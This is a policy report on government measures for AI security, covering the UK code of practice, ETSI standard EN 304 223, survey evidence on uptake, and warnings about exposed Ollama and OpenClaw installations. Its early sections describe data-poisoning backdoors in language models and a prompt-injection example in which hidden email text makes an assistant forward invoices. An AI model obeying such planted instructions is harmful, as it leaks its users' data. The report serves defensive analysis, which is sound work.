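# How governments promote security measures for AI, and which methods change what developers and users do

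## What governments ask for, and how to tell whether it works

AI security is the protection of AI models, their data and the systems around them from attackers. It is narrower than AI safety, which also covers whether a system behaves well when nobody attacks it. The UK government made much the same distinction in its 2024 consultation, *A call for views on the cyber security of AI*. Developers, who build or adapt AI models and systems, share the work of protection with users, who run or work with systems that others built. Users range from a bank with a customer-service chatbot to a student with a language model on a laptop.

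Governments want AI developers and users to do more about security. They publish guidance, help write standards, certify firms, collect promises from companies, run awareness campaigns, attach conditions to their own purchases and, most forcefully, pass laws. Most of these methods come from ordinary computer security, where some programmes have run for a decade or longer. The record on AI is much shorter. The guidelines for secure AI development that agencies from 18 countries endorsed date only from November 2023.

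### How attackers get at AI systems

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains an official taxonomy of attacks on AI. For models that predict or classify, the OECD's summary of the 2025 edition lists evasion (altering an input so that the model misjudges it), poisoning and attacks on privacy. For models that generate text or images, it also lists supply-chain attacks, prompt injection, misuse and the security of AI agents (systems that take actions as well as answer questions). A new draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), is open for comment until 18 December 2026. It uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI" because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US federal agencies to do so.

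Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that a model learns what the attacker wants. Language models learn largely from public text, and earlier research assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the training data, which is impractical for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly et al., 2025) tested this assumption by training models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 6 to 260 billion tokens (fragments of words). At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to implant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A hundred documents were generally too few.

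In the largest run, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. But the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, a limitation that *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) stresses. It is still unknown whether 250 documents could teach a far larger model something as complex as leaking data. Preventing poisoning is the developer's job, since only the developer sees the training data. Users who train a bought model further on their own documents take on that job too, and Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in this further training.

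Prompt injection means hiding instructions in text that an AI system reads, so that the system follows the attacker's instructions. Suppose a firm's AI assistant can read and send email. An attacker emails the firm and includes an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. If the assistant treats that text as a command, it forwards the invoices.

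In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compared prompt injection with SQL injection in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*. In SQL injection, an older attack, someone types a database command into a field such as the name field of a web form. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately, so that it never interprets the data as a command. A language model receives instructions and data as one run of text and predicts the next token, so the NCSC thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* reported the agency's warning that people who treat the two attacks alike put their systems at risk.

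Developers and users therefore share the work of limiting the damage. A developer can require a person's approval before the assistant sends anything, and a user can decline to connect it to important accounts. Such limits make the assistant less useful. The Record, a security news site, reported that the NCSC's author pointed to one proposed defence that its own proposer admitted would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

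Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two break-ins in October 2026. In the first, intruders used the company's internal credentials to get into customer accounts. In the second, they attacked an outside cloud provider and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). For a limited set of accounts, the breaches affected "secrets [passwords and digital keys], datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

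Yang (2026) summarizes Fireworks' bulletin in Chinese in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* and specifies that the incomplete models were unfinished weights. Yang also describes the attackers' aim as stealing access to AI models for resale, so the weights may have been a by-product. Preventing such theft is up to the developer and whoever stores the weights for it. Any Fireworks customers who were adapting models there were also developers, but they could do little about the security of their supplier's supplier.

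A competitor can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, the competitor asks the model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. US agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based firms had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Securing the weights does not prevent distillation, because the competitor needs only the access a customer has.

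Whether a server is open to the internet depends on how the user configures it. Ollama, a free program for running language models on one's own hardware, by default answers only requests from the same machine, but changing a single setting makes it answer anyone on the internet. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, found 175,108 open Ollama hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. The Hacker News (2026) reports that a little over 30% of them were in China. Nearly half of all the hosts advertised that they could use tools, such as running code or operating other software.

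The total overstates how many hosts were open at any one time, because many appeared only briefly. A core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. Users can prevent the exposure by keeping Ollama's default setting, which was already safe, or by requiring a login to reach the server.

### Why firms may protect too little

A firm that suffers a breach bears only part of the harm. After the Fireworks break-ins, Uber had to notify drivers that hackers had taken their licence details from Fireworks, and the total in state filings had reached nearly 7,900 people by mid-November (Stan, 2026, *Uber driver licence data stolen via Fireworks AI*). The drivers had no say in how Fireworks secured its machines. The attackers also reached chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of customer workspaces at Notion, a maker of office software (Arghire, 2026, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI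 Hack*).

For example, suppose a breach would cost a firm $1 million and other people $3 million, and a measure costing $50,000 a year would lower the yearly chance of a breach by two percentage points. The measure would reduce the firm's average yearly losses by $20,000 and total losses, including the firm's, by $80,000. It is worth its cost to society, but a firm that counts only its own losses will not buy it.

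The size of the gap depends on the attack. The owner of an open Ollama server pays for the electricity, but the people who receive the spam an attacker could write on it pay nothing towards securing it and have no way to do so. When attackers steal access to a paid AI service, the victim gets the bill. Yang cites a warning from Google and its security arm Mandiant that some companies had run up abnormal charges of more than $100,000 in a day, which is reason enough for a company to guard its keys. Loss of reputation should also give companies a reason to improve security, but there is no sign that the breaches at Fireworks deterred investors. In November it was discussing new funding at a valuation of $30 billion to $40 billion, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a story that Claims Journal carried. Investors had valued it at $17.5 billion in July. However, the talks may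 have begun before the breaches, and one company proves little.

The other reason is that buyers cannot tell how secure a product is. They can find out in an afternoon whether a chatbot answers well, but they cannot see whether its developer checked the training data or how many employees can copy the weights. A careful developer therefore has trouble charging extra for security, and competitors that neglect it can undercut its prices.

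A survey for the UK government's consultation covered 350 businesses that had adopted AI or were considering it. The sample came from seven sectors and does not represent British business as a whole. When asked whether they expected particular security features in AI companies' products, 39% said no and 33% were unsure. Some 47% had no security practices specific to AI, and 13% did not know whether they had any. The government interpreted these answers as a lack of knowledge, but buyers may assume that any reputable product is secure, and firms without special rules for AI may have good general ones. Among the firms with no AI-specific practices and no plans for any, 14% had not considered the matter or did not know enough about it, and another 14% said they used AI for nothing sensitive.

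These causes need different remedies. Advice helps a firm that does not know what to do, and a certificate lets a careful firm prove its care to buyers. Neither gives a firm much reason to spend money on preventing losses to strangers. To give firms that reason, a government has to make carelessness cost them more.

### The tools

| Tool | What it asks | What happens to those who ignore it |
|---|---|---|
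| Guidance, including codes of practice | Take the listed measures | Usually nothing |
| Standard | Meet requirements precise enough for an assessor to check | Nothing, unless a contract or a law refers to the standard |
| Certification | Pass an assessment against set requirements | No certificate, and perhaps the loss of buyers who want one |
| Public promise | Do what the company has said it will do | Criticism, and in some places legal trouble for misleading the public |
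| Awareness campaign | Notice a danger and change a habit | Nothing, apart from the danger itself |
| Purchasing condition | Meet a requirement in order to sell to the government | Loss of the contract |
| Legal duty | Do what the law requires | Fines, orders or a ban on sales |

In practice the tools overlap. A purchasing condition may require a certificate, and a law may make an existing code of practice mandatory. Their effect also depends on who checks compliance. Under self-attestation, an organisation declares its own compliance without an outside check, so a purchasing condition that sounds strict can require no more than a signed form.

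The UK government weighed most of these options in 2024 and preferred a voluntary code of practice that would feed into an international standard. It wanted more evidence before it regulated, and it wanted industry to lead any certification scheme. It thought an awareness campaign would be less effective than a code, because a code that developers follow leaves users with less to do. It also dropped an idea aimed directly at the buyer's problem, a guide in which each developer would tell customers how it had secured its product. The government was concerned about the burden on firms and possible legal liability, and it doubted that the guide would improve practice more than a code would. But liability would also have given customers a reason to trust what developers said in the guide.

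Even a legal duty works only if there is someone to enforce it against. SentinelLABS could not classify the network type of 19% of its observations, and when a server is in a private home, often no provider can switch it off.

### What counts as evidence

The weakest evidence that a programme works is that people have heard of the measure. Evidence that they say they follow it is somewhat better, and evidence from practice that an outsider can check is stronger still. The strongest evidence is a fall in incidents, since that is the programme's purpose.

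Governments can measure awareness cheaply to find out whether their message reached people, but not whether anyone acted on it. Evidence of stated practice, which the UK survey collected, is only as reliable as the person who fills in the form, who may not know what colleagues do and may want to look diligent.

The Ollama scan is a good example of how a security practice can be checked. SentinelLABS and Censys tested which servers answered instead of asking people what they did. A government could repeat such a scan before and after a warning. However, scans reach only systems that face the internet. An assessor has to work on site to find out whether a developer filtered its training data or who can copy its weights.

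Incidents are the right measure of whether security policies work, but they are the hardest to count accurately. Few attacks on AI have become public. A risk assessment for the UK government gathered 22 examples, and only a few were real-life incidents. Victims also do not always know what they have lost. On 9 October, Fireworks first reported that internal secrets had been accessed and that it had no sign of leaked account or model data. A month later, its investigators had found that billing records, datasets and unfinished weights were also affected. A firm may therefore report more incidents after it improves its monitoring, while a firm that fails to detect attacks reports none.

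Whatever its evidence, a government also needs to estimate what would have happened without the programme. About 63,000 of the Ollama hosts in the scan (36%) appeared exactly once. If a security agency had written to the owner of every open host and scanned again a month later, it would have found tens of thousands of servers gone and might have credited its letter, although many would have disappeared anyway. The agency could separate the letter's effect from ordinary turnover by writing to a random half of the owners and comparing the two halves.

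### The selection effect

Voluntary schemes are also hard to evaluate because the organisations that join are seldom typical. If careful organisations choose to join, members will differ from non-members even if the scheme has no effect. This difference is called a selection effect, and it is easy to mistake for a result of the scheme.

Suppose 1,000 firms each have a cyber insurance policy. A hundred of them are careful and have a 1% chance of making a claim in a given year. The other 900 have a 10% chance. A government then offers a security certificate that has no effect on anyone's risk. Careful firms are more likely to want one, so 80 of them get it, along with 20 of the others.

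| | Careful firms | Other firms | Expected claims | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified | 80 | 20 | 0.8 + 2.0 = 2.8 | 2.8% |
| Not certified | 20 | 880 | 0.2 + 88.0 = 88.2 | 9.8% |
| All firms | 100 | 900 | 91 | 9.1% |

The certificate had no effect, since the 1,000 firms would have made the same 91 claims without it. Certified firms still appear to make 71% fewer claims, because their claim rate is 2.8%, compared with 9.8% for the rest.

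If the certificate instead halves the risk of every firm that takes it, the certified group's claim rate drops to 1.4%. That is 86% below the rate for uncertified firms, so comparing the two groups still greatly overstates the true effect of 50%. Total claims fall from 91 to 89.6, or by about 1.5%, because most of the firms that joined were already unlikely to claim. If the same 100 certificates had gone only to the less careful firms, total claims would have fallen by five. A voluntary scheme can therefore help its members while doing little to improve a country's security.

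A low claim rate among certified firms may reflect a real effect of certification, but the rate alone cannot prove it. This applies to the insurance figure for Cyber Essentials, the UK's certificate for basic security measures. A better evaluation compares certified firms with uncertified ones that were equally careful beforehand, or tracks the same firms before and after they join. The best evidence comes from assigning places by lottery, or from a rule that requires some firms to join but not other, similar firms. If the law requires every firm to join, there is no selection effect, but there are also no firms outside the scheme, so an evaluator can only compare results with the years before the law.

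## The UK code of practice for AI security and the European standard built on it

In January 2025, the UK government published a code of practice on how developers and users of AI should protect it from attackers. By the end of that year, ETSI, a European standards body, had turned the code almost word for word into a European standard. Both documents are voluntary, so they are a test of what advice can achieve without penalties. Companies that sell AI security services know the code well, but there is no sign that anyone has counted how many developers follow it.

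### From joint guidelines to a European standard

The code grew out of the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which the NCSC and its American counterpart, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published in November 2023. Eighteen other countries endorsed the guidelines, according to a government letter published by UK Parliament. The government also wrote in the letter that the risks to AI models originate in their design and development, so it wanted security built in from the start.

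The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) drafted the code. From 15 May to 9 August 2024, it consulted on the draft and on its plan to have ETSI develop a global standard from it. DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 responses. Of the 116 that answered the question about the ETSI plan, 80% supported it. Support for the individual principles ranged from 83% to 90%. But people who answer a consultation already care about the subject, and supporting a principle doesn't commit them to following it.

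Respondents were less happy with the level of detail. Of the 107 who answered, only 45% thought the draft gave developers and others enough detail, while 32% thought it did not. DSIT described the 45% as a majority and kept the code general to avoid being prescriptive. It put the practical detail into a separate implementation guide, written by a security architect at the software company Kainos. NCSC says in its slides, *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Technical Standard*, that the guide links detailed actions to examples of how organisations use AI. DSIT also added a thirteenth principle, on disposing of data and models, and rejected a minority's call to make the requirements compulsory at once.

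DSIT published the final version, *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), on 31 January 2025. In April, ETSI issued its own version as a technical specification, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). After a three-month approval process, ETSI adopted the text on 8 December 2025 as a European Standard, EN 304 223, under the same title. Most of the industry heard the news in January, for instance through *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026) from techUK, the British technology sector's trade association.

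A European Standard carries more weight than a technical specification because national standards bodies have to adopt it. ETSI gave them until 30 September 2026 to adopt this one and withdraw any conflicting national standards. Estonia adopted it on 31 December 2025. These duties apply only to the standards bodies, so Estonian developers are still free to ignore the standard. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), lists no EU directive or regulation linked to the standard. ETSI notes which roles in the standard can match those in the EU's AI Act, but meeting the standard is not official proof that a firm meets the Act.

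| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK code of practice | 13 principles for protecting AI | Out since January 2025; the promised update had not appeared by July 2026 |
| TS 104 223 | ETSI's first version of the code | Out since April 2025 |
| EN 304 223 | The same requirements as a European Standard | Out since December 2025 |
| TR 104 128 | Guide to putting the requirements into practice | Out |
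| TS 104 216 | Method for assessing compliance | In development in January 2026; no sign of publication since |

ETSI also planned a report on generative AI, TR 104 159. According to Security World Market's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI*, it will cover deepfakes, misinformation and copyright as well as confidentiality, so its scope goes well beyond protecting AI from attackers.

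DSIT promised to revise the UK code to match the standard. In January 2026, techUK expected this "soon". In May, the code's web page, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025), still listed no change since the day of publication, and in July DSIT still said the update would come "shortly". The delay has done little harm, since the two texts hardly differ. ETSI copied the code so closely that the standard's definition of end-users still mentions "the voluntary Code", though it extended the definition of an operator to include maintenance and added the notes on the AI Act.

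### What the code requires at each stage

The code gives responsibilities to System Operators and Data Custodians as well as Developers. System Operators are organisations that deploy a model or system in their own infrastructure, and Data Custodians control the data that the model or system depends on. One organisation can have several roles. For example, a bank that adapts a model it has bought for its own staff is both a Developer and a System Operator. End-users, such as the bank's employees, have almost no duties beyond protecting sensitive data. The code does not cover academics whose systems will never be deployed.

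It also does not cover many of the people who leave Ollama servers open to the internet. A System Operator has to be a business or other organisation, so someone who runs an unmodified model at home is not one. Individuals count as Developers only if they create or adapt a model or system.

Each principle consists of several provisions, which use "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The code is voluntary, so even the requirements apply only to organisations that choose to follow it. DSIT expects those organisations to meet every requirement, but they face no penalty if they don't.

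The April specification has 72 separate provisions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. The European Standard also has 72, of which 49 contain at least one "shall" and the other 23 are only recommendations.

| Stage | Principles | Provisions | Provisions with a "shall" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Teach staff about threats to AI; 2. Design for security as well as performance; 3. Assess threats and manage risks; 4. Keep people able to oversee the system | 26 | 18 |
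| Development | 5. Track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test | 31 | 22 |
| Deployment | 10. Inform and support end-users and others affected | 5 | 4 |
| Maintenance | 11. Provide security updates; 12. Monitor the system | 8 | 3 |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models safely | 2 | 2 |

The provision on permissions is the design-stage provision most relevant to prompt injection. It requires Developers and System Operators to give an AI system only the access to other systems that it needs for its job. A firm whose assistant only summarises email would therefore have to stop it from sending any. Hidden instructions in an email could still mislead the assistant, but it could not forward invoices to an attacker.

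At the development stage, Developers "shall" protect confidential model weights in a "proportionate" way. They "shall" also protect any access they sell to outsiders, for example by limiting how fast a customer can query the model. These limits slow distillation, although a competitor can open many accounts to get around them. Developers "should", but are not required to, make sure their contracts with cloud companies support the other requirements, even though attackers reached Fireworks AI's development machines through an outside cloud provider.

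The provisions on deployment are mostly about communication. System Operators shall tell end-users how the system uses and stores their data, what its limitations are, and when a security update concerns them. Whoever retires a system shall securely delete its data and configuration details.

The code's maintenance provisions are its least demanding. They require System Operators to log what the system and its users do ("shall") but only recommend analysing the logs ("should"), so an organisation can comply without analysing them. A design-stage provision recommends that Developers and System Operators continuously monitor their infrastructure. DSIT said in its consultation response that it had strengthened this provision to "shall", but the published code and the standard both still use "should".

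### Two principles in detail

Principle 8, on documentation, applies mainly to Developers. It requires them to record how they designed the system and how they plan to maintain it. When they give parts of a model to others, it also requires them to publish a cryptographic hash of each part. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the hash. Someone who downloads a model can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one to check for tampering. The draft only recommended hashes, but DSIT made them a requirement after the consultation.

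Developers who train on public data shall also document how they obtained it, where it came from and how the model uses it. DSIT's reason is data poisoning, which a developer is likely to discover only after training, if at all. The remaining provisions are advice. Developers should record at least the source of the data, such as the address of each web page, and the date and time they collected it. They should give their documentation to the organisations that run the system, and log changes to the system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's question).

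Suppose a researcher discovers that someone planted 250 poisoned pages on a popular website and that they stayed up for a week in March. A developer that recorded addresses and times can check whether it collected any of those pages. Another developer recorded only that it gathered text from public websites in the spring and used it to train the model. That record arguably satisfies the "shall" requirement, but the developer can't use it to find out whether it collected the poisoned pages. Recording the addresses and times is optional. Even a perfect record only helps to trace poisoning and doesn't prevent it.

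Under Principle 9, on testing, Developers shall put every model or system through a security assessment before they release it, and System Operators shall test it again before they deploy it, with the Developer's help. Both should use independent testers with the right skills, and Developers should share their findings with System Operators. Developers should also check that a model's answers do not let outsiders reconstruct its training data or other secrets.

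Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot that the developer's own staff have tested, and the developer tells the hospital that it passed. A hospital technician then tries a few attacks one afternoon, with one of the developer's engineers on the phone. Both organisations appear to have met their requirements, although no outsider has examined the chatbot and the hospital has not seen the developer's results. The provisions do not specify which attacks to try or what counts as a pass. DSIT's draft was more detailed, but DSIT cut the detail after some respondents found it too prescriptive and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming (testing a system by attacking it).

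### No agreed way to check compliance

General wording works well in advice because it suits a start-up as well as a bank. But a standard is supposed to let an assessor decide whether an organisation complies, and several of these requirements are too vague for that. One requires AI systems to be able to "withstand adversarial AI attacks". The NCSC thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, so no system built on a language model can meet this requirement if an assessor takes it literally. A sensible assessor would ask for reasonable resistance, but two assessors might disagree about how much is reasonable, or about which protections for model weights are "proportionate".

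TS 104 216, the document on conformity assessment, should settle such questions. EN 304 223 already refers to it as guidance on evaluating AI systems against the standard. But in January 2026 Wired-Gov, a public-sector news site, reported that TS 104 216 was still in development, and there is no sign that ETSI has published it since. Until it does, an organisation that says it follows the standard is in effect relying on its own assessment.

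One of DSIT's two main arguments for following the code is that firms could use their compliance to stand out from competitors. The lack of an agreed assessment weakens this argument, because buyers cannot tell a careful firm's statement from a careless one's. Some respondents to the consultation suggested creating a certification scheme or using government purchasing to promote the code. DSIT replied that it was talking to the certification industry and to colleagues in charge of purchasing.

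DSIT's other argument was that following the code would prevent costly attacks. Of the 65 organisations that answered a question about the cost of compliance, 62% expected financial or other effects, though very few gave figures. DSIT said it believed the impact of a successful attack outweighed the cost of good security. That comparison omits the likelihood of an attack and the share of the loss that would fall on other people. Because the code is voluntary, each firm decides what to spend on security, and both factors matter to that decision.

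### Security companies know the code

The most favourable figures about the code come from companies that sell AI security services. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) reports a survey of 50 of them, which the research company Pye Tait Consulting carried out between 26 November 2025 and 30 January 2026. Another study had put the number of such companies in the UK at 111.

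| Survey item | Result |
|---|---|
| Knew of the code | 92% |
| Said they knew it in detail | 48% |
| Referred to it when creating or selling services | 50% |
| Referred to it when dealing with clients | 16% |
| Expected influence on their own work, from 1 to 10 | 6.1 on average |
| Said more demand from clients would help them to expand their services | 70% |
| Said legislation would help them to expand their services | 51% |

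These companies make money by helping developers and users with security, and they are not the developers that the code mainly addresses. They have a commercial reason to know the code and to hope that others will follow it, so a survey of them would not show how many developers do so.

Even for security companies, 92% may be too high. DSIT advertised the survey in its newsletter, and more than half of those who knew the code had first heard of it from DSIT. Companies that read the newsletter are more likely both to answer the survey and to know the code. The interviewers also named the code when they asked about it, which made it easy to say yes. In the same survey, 86% said they knew the "global standard" for AI security, although ETSI did not adopt EN 304 223 until 12 days after the survey began. Many may have had the April specification in mind, but some may have wanted to look well informed.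 DSIT itself warns that companies may give a government client flattering answers.

The 50% is better evidence, because the question about which guidelines companies used came before any mention of the code, though it is still self-reported. Slightly more companies mentioned NCSC guidance (58%) or their own internal processes (54%). Only 16%, or eight companies, said they referred to the code when dealing with clients, so the code may not be reaching many developers this way.

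The average of 6.1 for expected influence is harder to interpret. Only those who already knew the code or the standard were asked, and AI security companies most often answered five. Many companies that gave scores of eight or more said that the code reinforced what they already did. DSIT wrote that it acted "less as a catalyst for change" than as a confirmation of existing practice, though its summary combines the comments of AI security companies with those of 200 software security companies, which answered a parallel survey about a different code. A high score can therefore mean that a company approves of the code without having changed anything because of it. Some of those who gave middling scores wanted more enforcement.

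The answers about demand and legislation also need some caution. Half of the companies thought that a law forcing developers to secure their AI would help them expand, which is unsurprising because it would bring them customers. More of them chose client demand, which suggests that they could do more if developers asked for it. One company suggested that buyers should require suppliers to follow the code when they award contracts.

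Price may be one obstacle to demand. The companies estimated that 35% of their AI security services were free to clients, while 37% cost £50,000 a year or more. DSIT concluded from the range of prices that cost was unlikely to be a significant barrier for smaller developers. That is true only if the free services cover what a small developer needs, which the survey did not establish. Some help is also hard to find, since 27% of the companies offered nothing to help dispose of data and models.

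DSIT concluded that uptake could improve if the government aimed awareness campaigns, incentives or enforcement at technology producers and their customers, two groups the survey left out.

### Most businesses that use AI have no security practices for it

DSIT and the Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) gives a better picture of ordinary firms. The polling company Ipsos surveyed a representative sample of 2,112 UK businesses between August and December 2025. Of these, 21% had adopted AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were actively considering it. Among these three groups together (31% of businesses), 24% had security practices for managing the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to.

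So about 7% of all businesses were interested in AI and had practices for securing it. The 24% may understate the share of actual users with such practices, because the group includes firms that have not started using AI and have little to secure. But even if every firm with such practices was already using AI, they would make up only about 35% of AI adopters.

A "yes" also doesn't mean that a firm follows the code. A firm might say it has a practice because it has a rule against pasting customers' details into a chatbot, even if nobody there has heard of the code.

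The survey's summary gives no figure for awareness of the AI code, but 22% of businesses recognised the government's separate code on software security, compared with 81% of the software security companies in DSIT's other survey. The software code is aimed mainly at firms that sell software, so many businesses have little need to know it. Still, the gap is a reason not to treat the 92% figure for the AI code as evidence of awareness among businesses that use AI.

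These figures do not show a clear trend when compared with DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), the survey of 350 businesses for the consultation. Of the 239 firms in that survey that already used AI, 47% had no AI-specific practices and 40% had some. Comparing that 40% with the later 24% suggests that security deteriorated after the code came out, but comparing the 47% with the later 31% who had no plans for any practices suggests that it improved.

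Neither conclusion is sound, because the earlier figures cover only current users of AI, while the later ones include firms that were still considering using it. The later survey also reported plans to introduce practices within a year as a separate answer, whereas the earlier one asked only whether users had any practices in place.

The samples differ even more. In 2024, DSIT's researchers interviewed 50 firms in each of seven groups of industries, chosen because AI was likely to be common there or because an attack could do great harm to society. They deliberately included many medium and large firms and did not adjust the results to match British business as a whole. They called 10,924 businesses and interviewed 3% of them, though many of the others did not use AI or could not be reached.

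The firms that took part were unusually careful about security. Some 29% said they followed Cyber Essentials, compared with 5% of businesses in the 2023 breaches survey. They were also twice as likely to have assessed their security risks. Firms like these would probably have reported more AI security practices than the average firm in any year.

It is also unclear what the practices involved. The researchers asked firms that had or planned AI-specific practices to describe them, and 29% could not. Another 27% mentioned firewalls, which are part of ordinary computer security.

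### No published plan to measure uptake

When the government proposed the code in 2024, it planned to monitor uptake and effectiveness to decide whether regulation was necessary, according to techUK's *Government invites views on interventions to secure Artificial Intelligence*. techUK asked for more detail on how the government would do this in its consultation response, *Call for views on the Cyber Security of AI* (2024). It pointed out that an earlier voluntary code, for internet-connected devices, had become law because too few firms followed it, and said its members wanted to know whether to expect the same.

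techUK had other objections. Most of the members who contributed saw no need for a new national code and wanted the government to apply existing security standards to AI first. They also complained that the draft was a standard in disguise, because it contained requirements, yet lacked the practical detail that a standard needs. This second criticism has aged well. DSIT's implementation guide added examples, but an assessor still has no published method for applying the requirements.

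DSIT's response in January 2025 contained no plan for measuring uptake. DSIT said its priority was to "socialise" the code and the guide and to develop the standard, and it promised more meetings with industry. In late 2025, the AI Standards Hub, which follows the development of AI standards, expected DSIT and its partners to promote training, workshops and documents that map the standard to other frameworks. These activities may help to spread the code, but they would not show whether developers had changed what they do.

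The government does not appear to have published an evaluation since then. The survey of security companies comes closest, but it left out developers, and the breaches survey did not measure whether firms follow the code. None of the code's 72 provisions requires an organisation to tell the government that it is complying, so the code does not produce a list of organisations that follow it.

The breaches survey could help measure the code's effect if it repeats its questions about AI, so that answers can be compared from year to year. But it first included them in August 2025, seven months after the code came out, so there is no comparable figure from before. A rise in later years could also have other causes, such as news of attacks or pressure from insurers.

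For developers, DSIT could start with the requirements that produce public evidence. The code requires developers to publish a policy for people who want to report security flaws and to release hashes for the model components they share. A researcher could look for both on the websites of a random sample of AI developers and repeat the check each year. Archived copies of those websites might show which developers had published these items before January 2025.

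## Awareness aimed at users: the OpenClaw warnings and trials of staff training

The UK code includes little for end-users to do because DSIT expected secure products to reduce their work. This approach doesn't help when people install a powerful program themselves and choose its settings. Many people did this with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in early 2026. Three Chinese agencies warned the public about it within six weeks, but nobody seems to have used the same method to count open installations before and after the warnings. The evidence on staff training is much stronger, but it concerns phishing (emails that trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful links), and most of it is discouraging.

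### What OpenClaw can reach

OpenClaw, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, runs on the user's own computer or on a rented server. Its owner writes an instruction in ordinary language, such as "sort this week's invoices", and the agent operates the machine to carry it out. The agent can run commands and connect to messaging apps. It can also read local files, install extensions, call outside services and read environment variables, according to GMT8 Press' *National Internet Emergency Response Center issues a security risk warning for OpenClaw* (2026). Environment variables are settings that programs take from the operating system, and people often keep passwords and digital keys in them.

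An open OpenClaw installation can let a stranger use the whole computer, rather than just a model as with an open Ollama server. Whoever controls the agent can read what it reads and send messages in the owner's name. Some installations that can be reached from the internet ask for a password, which makes them harder to take over. But SecurityScorecard, a company that rates organisations' security, warned on 9 February that attackers could take over tens of thousands of installations through badly set access controls or known flaws, according to SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026).

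Blocking access to an installation from the internet removes only part of the danger. An agent that browses the web can still read a page with hidden instructions and leak its owner's data. The Hacker News described this form of prompt injection in its account of one Chinese warning. The Chinese security company Qihoo 360 also found that a flaw in how OpenClaw handled media let an ordinary member of a group chat that included the agent steal files from the agent's server, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese cybersecurity firm 360 uncovers high-severity vulnerability in OpenClaw* (2026).

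### What the agencies told users

The first Chinese warning came on 5 February from the National Vulnerability Database, which the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology runs. The ministry had found people running OpenClaw with inadequate security settings, according to StratNews Global's *China Flags OpenClaw’s Security Risks*. The ministry urged users to check whether their installation faced the public internet, close any access they did not need, and review permissions and passwords. It also recommended stronger "identity authentication, access control, data encryption and security auditing" (CGTN, 2026).

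A company's security team would know what to do with that list, but a hobbyist might not, and OpenClaw was easy for hobbyists to get. China Daily (2026) reported that China's large cloud companies all offered to install it on a rented server with one click. The same article covered the second warning, issued on 10 March by CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, which called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile".

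CNCERT's instructions required continuing work from users, who were told to take extensions only from trusted sources, switch off automatic updates, watch for security patches and install them promptly (CGTN, 2026). Automatic updates carry a risk, because an attacker who gains control of an extension can use one to deliver harmful code. But a user who switches them off and then forgets to look for patches may end up less secure than before.

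Three days later, the Ministry of Public Security's information centre warned about the growing number of installations open to the internet. It found risks in the program's architecture, default configuration and handling of vulnerabilities, Zhao (2026) reported. The centre published the alert on WeChat, China's main messaging app, where CNCERT had also posted.

Agencies elsewhere repeated CNCERT's warning, including Thailand's cyber emergency team on 16 March. The web page for ThaiCERT's *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026) showed 392 views. The agency may have reached more people through other channels, but publishing a warning does not ensure that it reaches the people who run the software.

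Chinese users also received encouragement to use OpenClaw. Local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were subsidising companies that built on OpenClaw, and people gathered outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have it installed, according to press reports cited in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026).

On 11 March, Chinese authorities barred government agencies and state-run enterprises from installing OpenClaw on office devices, and bank employees had to declare any copies they already had. These were orders from an employer, not advice, so even if OpenClaw disappeared from those offices, that would be weak evidence that warnings work on the public.

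### The scans do not show whether the warnings worked

CyberDesserts, a security blog, made what seems to be the only before-and-after comparison. SecurityScorecard had counted more than 135,000 open installations in February. On 31 March, CyberDesserts searched Censys' data and found 63,070, or 53% fewer. The blog concluded that publicity and repeated security warnings "appear to have had a real effect".

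However, the two figures come from different scanners. CyberDesserts considers them comparable because both companies identify a program by how it responds, not only by the name it gives. But two such scanners can still search different ports, recognise different versions and treat machines that have gone offline differently. Part of the 53% may therefore come from differences between SecurityScorecard's and Censys's methods.

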